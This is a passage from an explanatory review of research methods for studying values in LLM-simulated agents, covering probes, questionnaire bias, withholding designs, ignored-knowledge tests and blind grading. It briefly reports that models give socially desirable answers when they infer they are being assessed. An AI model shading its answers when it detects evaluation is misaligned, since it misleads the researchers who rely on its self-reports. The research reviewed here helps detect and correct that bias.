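Asking a question may also change the model's internal state before it answers. Martorell and Bianchi (*Don't Ask*, 2026) studied this with *probes*, which estimate a state from a model's internal numbers. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, partly by comparing a model's activity when it acted happy and when it acted sad. They followed these states through 100 conversations per model. After each reply, they used a separate branch of the conversation to ask the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was.

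The question shifted the probed state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the state at the same point after an ordinary user message. Where the model's rating was clearly related to its state, the state before the question explained an average of 2% of the variation in ratings, and the state after it explained 13.6%. A researcher who asks the question to learn how the conversation affected the model therefore gets a rating that reflects the state after the question more than the state before it.

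Asking about happiness shifted the probes, but so did asking about the length of the previous reply, by 3.1 standard deviations. The shift therefore came from being asked for a number or from the change of subject. The same could be true of a values questionnaire. If agents give more money after filling one in, the researcher can't tell whether being asked about values caused the change unless other agents have filled in an equally long questionnaire about something else.

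The study does not show whether such a shift lasts long enough to affect a later choice, because the researchers removed each question before the conversation continued. The probe after the question may also partly detect the number that the model is about to write. The study measured emotional states, which may be easier to disturb than values. However, larger models did not give ratings that tracked their earlier state any better.

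### Answers that look good

The answers that remain in a conversation may be inaccurate to begin with. In 2024, Salecha and colleagues found that language models shift towards socially desirable answers on personality questionnaires when they can infer that they are being assessed, as Martorell and Bianchi note. The models in that study are now old, but the conditions for the bias remain, because the items in a values questionnaire make its subject fairly obvious to a model, even when researchers reword them to hide it.

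This bias can push a study's results in opposite directions, depending on its design. Suppose an agent rates benevolence 6 and power 1 because those answers look good, although its choices favour neither value. If it chooses in a separate session, it keeps 9 of the 10 dollars, and the researcher reports a value-action gap that comes partly from the flattering answers. If it chooses in the same session, it can still see its ratings and may give away 5 dollars to match them. The researcher then finds that values predict behaviour, although the questionnaire is no more accurate.

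Centring the scores corrects for respondents who rate everything high, but not for those who rate benevolence higher and power lower to look good.

A better remedy is *desirability-matched forced choice*. Judges first rate how admirable each statement sounds, and the researcher then pairs statements about different values that have similar ratings. The agent might have to choose between "I look after the people close to me" and "I make up my own mind". Because these sound about equally admirable, the agent can't just pick the better-sounding one, and because it must choose, it can't rate every value highly. Pairing "I look after the people close to me" with "I like telling others what to do" wouldn't work, because the first sounds much more admirable.

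Forced choices produce only relative scores, which suits Schwartz's theory. But one value's score can rise only if another's falls, so the method itself creates some negative correlations between values. Each pair also has to appear in both orders, since many models favour an option for its position or letter. Power is hard to match with other values, because few statements about wanting control over others sound as admirable as one about helping them. One that does, such as wanting to lead a team to success, may well measure achievement instead.

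## Ways to withhold value information, and their costs

A language model draws on its training and its context when it makes a choice. Unless a researcher retrains a copy for each character, every agent has the same training, so whatever makes a benevolent agent behave differently from a power-seeking one must be in the context. If the researcher removes every trace of the profile, the agents become identical, and the study just measures the model's default preferences repeatedly.

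Withholding therefore has to mean something narrower. Researchers have four main designs, which they can combine:

| What stays with the researcher | What the agent sees | Bias this reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The names and scores of the values | A life story or memories, then the choice | Picking the option that matches a label | The model may miss the value, or infer other things from the story |
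| The agent's questionnaire answers | The profile or story, then the choice | Reactivity | Only the shared prompt connects the answers with the choice |
| The purpose of the study | One version of the choice, with no mention of the others | Producing the expected result | The model fills in unstated details |
| The profile, which the grader doesn't see | No change | Approval of anything that resembles the profile | The grader can misread motives |

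### A completed questionnaire instead of a description

Yehudai and colleagues tested a version that removes the value's name but keeps most of the information. A model with the usual two-sentence description first filled in the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers then put the completed questionnaire into the prompt for the behaviour tasks, either alone or together with the description. The questionnaire's job here is to deliver the profile, not to measure it. These are the similarity scores with human value–behaviour correlations, averaged over the five tasks:

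| Model | Description | Both | Questionnaire alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.6 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.9 | 65.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.5 | 66.7 | 60.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51.1 | 54.4 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.9 | 37.1 | 18.4 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 61.8 | 55.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.4 | 41.2 | 16.8 |
| Average | 59.0 | 55.6 | 41.5 |

The averages hide a split among the seven models. Four did about as well with the questionnaire as with the description. The other three barely reproduced the human pattern with the questionnaire, and adding it to the description made their results worse. Yehudai and colleagues suggest that stronger models are better at using implicit cues. Qwen3 is a clear exception, because it was one of these three despite being the largest model and scoring best in the main behaviour tests.

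The 59.0 is slightly below the 59.8 average in the paper's main results, which use the same descriptions and tasks. Two models differ by much more. Qwen3 scores 68.0 in the main results and 56.4 here, while Llama 3 8B scores 45.8 there and 50.9 here. The other five models differ by less than a point. Population weighting can't explain the mismatch, which is just as large when all ten types have equal weight. Leaving out a task would have changed the other models' averages too. The paper gives no explanation. Those two models may have been run separately, but that is only a guess. The main finding still holds, because 16.8 is far below either of Qwen3's baselines. But differences of a few points between conditions mean little if a baseline can move by almost 12.

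### Turning answers into a life story

A completed questionnaire still shows the agent forty statements about what matters to people. A life story can convey the same priorities through events, such as years spent caring for a relative.

Some life stories do not hide a person's values. *ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) built stories from the World Values Survey, in which each person answers 290 questions. A language model grouped 232 of a person's answers by theme and turned them into a continuous narrative addressed to "you". The system then predicted the person's answers to other survey questions in three parallel steps, which dealt with thoughts, emotions and behaviour, and a final step combined the predictions. It was over 10% more accurate than a system that looked up relevant answers for each question, although the gain comes from the whole system and not the stories alone.

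Du and colleagues say they use stories because hundreds of separate answers take up space and are hard for a model to combine, while looking up only a few gives an incomplete picture of the person. They therefore required the story to keep specific values and numerical responses unaltered. If a person rated religion as very important, their story includes that rating. This changes the format of the value information, but all of it is still in the decision input.

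Changing the format can have its own drawback. *Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) used data on 522 Korean adults in their thirties. The data covered 65 items, including family background, education, social norms and attitudes to the arts, but not Schwartz's values. For both an art exhibition and a concert, participants said whether they would go at the regular price, whether they would go if they could name their own price, and how much they would then pay. Three models answered in the role of these people, given the 65 items as either a survey or a biography.

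| People for whom the model got every answer right | Survey format | Story format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.02% | 0.19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.41% | 1.34% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.96% | 0.38% |

GPT-4o's figures correspond to 21 of 522 people with the survey format and 1 with the story. Choi and colleagues suspect that a narrative distracts the model from the details that matter for the decision. But the measure is extremely strict, and the formats scored similarly on single questions. GPT-4o correctly answered the question about naming one's own price for the concert 70.5% of the time with the survey format and 69.2% with the story. It got both yes-or-no questions about the concert right more often with the story (53%) than with the survey format (46%).

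After the first question in this comparison, the researchers also replaced the model's earlier answers in the context with the real person's. This raised Qwen's accuracy on the amount paid for the concert from 10% to 34% in the survey format. Supplying the real answers is a legitimate way to predict a person's next answer, but a study of whether the persona drives the choice would have to remove them, because they are much more closely related to the choice than anything in the biography.

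### Checking a story for leaked answers

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the digital twins, separated the profile from the decision much more fully in *HEART-Bench*. They wrote profiles for 11 invented characters, each with Big Five scores, a short statement of the character's "self-value logic" and eight typical behaviours. A language model used each profile to write 1,000 memories from ages 6 to 50. For each character, in the same 64 situations, the tested model was given the character's number, occupation and some relevant memories, and picked the character's response from four options. The wrong options were what other characters would do in that situation.

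Their reason for hiding the profile is that people, and believable characters, reveal their values through what they have lived through, so a good model should be able to infer them. They weren't trying to protect a measurement from circularity, but their checks are useful for that purpose too:

- They tested the models without memories. Accuracy was between 24.5% and 29.1%, where guessing gives 25%, so occupation and the wording of the options gave away very little.
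- Each memory came with a psychological conclusion and a summary of the behaviour it would lead to. The models never received these, only memory systems' output based on the narratives.
- A language model screened all 673 questions for labels, formatting or extra explanation that could reveal the answer.
- They swapped memories between characters.

Swapping the memories is the most informative check. On 176 questions, the 16 models averaged 42.6% accuracy with the right character's memories of relevant events, 36.7% with random memories from the same character, and 23.5% with another character's relevant memories. The models' choices therefore depended on whose memories they were given. About two thirds of the improvement over guessing remained with random memories, which suggests that the models picked up something general about the character rather than only copying what the character had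 done in a similar situation.

Withholding the profile lowered scores considerably. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model, scored 64.9% with memories alone, 73.0% with the profile alone and 77.7% with both. Four psychology students who read the same memories, without the profile, averaged 80.8% on a subset where the model scored 64.0%. The students could compare options across questions, which may have helped them a little, but the memories evidently contained information that the model failed to use. If an agent with a life story doesn't act on its assigned value, the researcher can't tell at first whether the value had no influence or the model never worked out what the value was.

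Peng and colleagues' stories are also less independent of the profile than real memories would be. The model that wrote them had the full profile, including the eight behaviours, and experts chose the correct answers by judging which response fitted that profile. A high score therefore shows that a model can recover a character someone designed, not that a person with those memories would act that way. Five of the eight earlier benchmarks Peng and colleagues compare also hide the profile, but none of those five tests what the character would decide, so there is little to compare these results with.

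### Keeping the measurement out of the conversation

Hiding questionnaire answers is the easiest design, because the researcher only has to run the questionnaire and the choice in separate conversations. The experiments on separate sessions showed that this can make an apparent link between self-reports and behaviour disappear. The two conversations then share only the model and the prompt, but a profile in the prompt can still make the answers and the choice match by itself.

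A researcher can also measure values without a questionnaire. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the programmer and the gym, chose their automated tool, GPV, partly because nobody has to answer questions about values, so the measurement can't affect the behaviour. This avoids reactivity but not circularity. If the tool infers benevolence from an agent's gift, the gift can't count as evidence that benevolence predicts giving. The researcher needs one set of behaviour to measure the value and another to test the prediction.

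### Telling the model to ignore something

Sometimes a researcher can't remove the information because the model learned it in training. Bose found that some textbook effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Leaving out the name is therefore a sensible start, but the model may still recognise the set-up. Bose plans to test incorrect labels, which would show whether a model produces the effect associated with the label or the one associated with the task.

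An instruction such as "you know nothing about psychology experiments" may not stop a model from using what it knows. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a similar instruction on product knowledge. They told personas that they had never heard of an item such as psyllium husk, a fibre supplement. When two models were asked 96 questions each, the personas always agreed that they didn't know the item. But on a seven-point scale, personas rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than invented items with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb". The gap appeared in all five models tested.

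For items with a bad record, the average gap between real items and their invented twins was close to zero (0.08) only because two opposite effects cancelled out, so a check that pools all the questions would miss them. Real items scored 0.36 points lower in the two product groups where the question was closest to a documented hazard, and 0.44 points higher when the items were companies or organisations.

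These gaps are small compared with those for personas written as experts, who were free to use what they knew and rated good and bad items at least 2.8 points apart. Real names may also sound more trustworthy than invented ones, and Lee and colleagues had no human comparison. The study concerns facts about products, not values. Even so, it is a good reason not to accept an agent's claim that it doesn't know what a study is about, and to delete a value profile from the context when possible instead of telling the agent to ignore it.

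### What the model fills in

The main objection to withholding information is that a language model fills in what the prompt leaves out. A human participant has an income, a family and a history whether or not the experimenter mentions them, but a simulated person's unstated details are only what the model infers from the prompt. Changing one detail in the prompt can therefore change the unstated ones too.

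Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, described 40 grocery products to GPT-4o mini at prices from zero to twice the normal price, without mentioning that the price varied. When they asked the model to fill in other details, raising the price also raised its estimates of what the customer had paid last time, what competing products cost and how long the product would keep. The simulated customers bought most at middling prices, whereas about 1,000 people in a matching survey bought less as prices rose.

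In the 10-dollar choice, the model might picture the benevolent agent as religious and the power-seeking one as rich. The researcher would then attribute to benevolence an effect that is partly due to religion or money. A life story makes this problem worse in one respect, because it contains many details that could also affect the choice. Hiding the most obvious cue doesn't solve the problem, since GPT-5-mini relied more on the remaining details when researchers removed the three most influential ones.

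Gui and Toubia argue that better models won't remove the problem, because the prompt itself is ambiguous. It can stand for two questions with different correct answers:

*P(shares | someone has made this person benevolent)*

*P(shares | this person happens to be benevolent)*

For the first question, the model should keep everything except benevolence the same, but for the second it is right to assume whatever usually goes with benevolence, so it can't answer both correctly from the same prompt.

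This distinction also partly answers the objection. A researcher who only wants to know whether benevolent people share more is asking the second question, so related differences in religion or income are part of the answer if they are realistic. They become a problem when the researcher claims that the value itself caused the sharing. Psychologists can check answers to the second question against people like Schwartz's students, but they have much less evidence for checking answers to the first.

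Another reply is to state the missing details. In Gui and Toubia's study, this worked only up to a point. They compared the model's purchases with those of real people, using descriptions of increasing length:

| What the prompt says about the customer | Average error in purchase probability |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic details | 0.225 |
| The same, plus how easily the person spends money | 0.097 |
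| 25 details | 0.203 |
| 30 details | 0.193 |

The researchers suspect that the model gives too much weight to anything the prompt mentions. When they stated a competitor's price for Coca-Cola, every simulated customer bought Coke if its price was no higher than the competitor's and refused if it was higher. But they added the details in only one order, so the rise in error may come from particular details rather than the length of the list. For a values study, it would be sensible to fix the few details most likely to affect the choice, such as income, at the same level for all agents.

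Gui and Toubia prefer to disclose the design rather than hide it. Their revised prompt says that prices are random, gives their range and explains that each customer sees only one. This reduced the error in every model they tested, by between 1% and over 60%. For GPT-4o mini, it fell from 0.532 to 0.397. But the revised prompt also changes the model's role from the customer to "an expert in predicting customer behavior", so some of the improvement may come from that.

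The change of role matters for research on agents. An expert's forecast of what a benevolent person would do can be valuable, but it is not a decision made by a simulated person. Explaining the design to the agent itself reveals the expected result, which hiding the purpose was supposed to prevent. As a compromise, the researcher can keep the agent uninformed and test for hidden assumptions in separate conversations, by asking the model to fill in each character's income, religion and age, as Gui and Toubia did with prices. If the answers differ between the two groups, the researcher can rewrite the stories.

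### Hiding the profile from the grader

No grader is needed when the agent's action is a sum of money, but someone has to decide what a written reply expresses, preferably without having read the profile.

HEART-Bench roughly illustrates how much it can matter whether judges see the intended answers. A language model that could see them screened the 673 questions and found no problems. Three experts who couldn't see them independently answered 176 of the questions, and on 19 of these, one expert disagreed with the intended answer. A fourth expert then decided that all 19 were acceptable. The comparison isn't clean because the model and the experts had different tasks, but only the experts' answers showed which questions were debatable.

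A grader without the profile should rate which values the reply expresses, and the researcher can then compare those ratings with the profile. The researcher also has to remove phrases that reveal the profile, such as "as someone who values benevolence", which agents sometimes write.

The same act can serve different values, so a grader who sees only the act may misjudge the value behind it. An agent that keeps the 10 dollars for a sick brother is benevolent in Schwartz's sense, but the grader will probably record self-interest. Showing the grader the agent's explanation helps, unless the explanation only repeats the profile.

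### A small worked design

Suppose a researcher writes life stories for benevolent and power-seeking characters and gives each agent 10 dollars to share or keep. All the numbers here are invented. Each group has 100 agents, and the researcher runs the experiment in three ways:

| What is in the context before the choice | Benevolent agents that share | Power agents that share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
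| Life story and value labels | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Life story only | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| Life story, then a completed values questionnaire | 70% | 25% | 45 points |

The 25 points are the best evidence that the characters' histories affect sharing, since the agents see no label showing which option fits. They don't yet show that benevolence is responsible. To show that, the researcher needs pairs of stories that differ only in the episodes that express the value, with equal incomes and similar backgrounds. None of the episodes should involve dividing money with a stranger, or the agent could simply repeat what its character did before.

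Adding the labels raises the difference by 55 points. Some of this increase probably comes from the model matching an option to a label, but the labels may also clarify stories that were too vague. To check, researchers can ask people or another model to guess the value from the stories alone. If they nearly always guess correctly, vagueness is a poor explanation for the 55 points, although the tested model may still be a worse reader than they are. Researchers can also give some agents a benevolent story with a power label and others a power story with a benevolence label. If the agents' choices follow the label, the story has little influence once a label is present.

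Answering the questionnaire before the choice adds 20 points to the difference between agents that have only a story. The experiment still needs a control in which agents answer an equally long questionnaire on an unrelated subject, such as food. If the food questionnaire raises the difference by 5 points, to 30, then 5 of the 20 points come from answering any questionnaire and 15 from the content of this one. The researcher could also show agents the questions without having them answer, to separate the effect of the questions from that of the agents' own answers.

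Among Schwartz's students, the corresponding difference was 52 points. The condition with the questionnaire comes closest to this, but that doesn't show it is the most realistic. The agents can look back at their survey answers, which the students couldn't do, so a similar difference could have a different cause.

The sample also provides less evidence than its size suggests. Even with 100 independent agents in each group, the margin of error is about 13 points for the difference of 25 and 18 points for the increase of 20, so the questionnaire's effect is barely distinguishable from zero. If the 100 benevolent agents share only five life stories, they aren't independent, and one unusually touching story could produce much of the result. The researcher would need to write more stories, because running the same ones more often wouldn't solve this problem.
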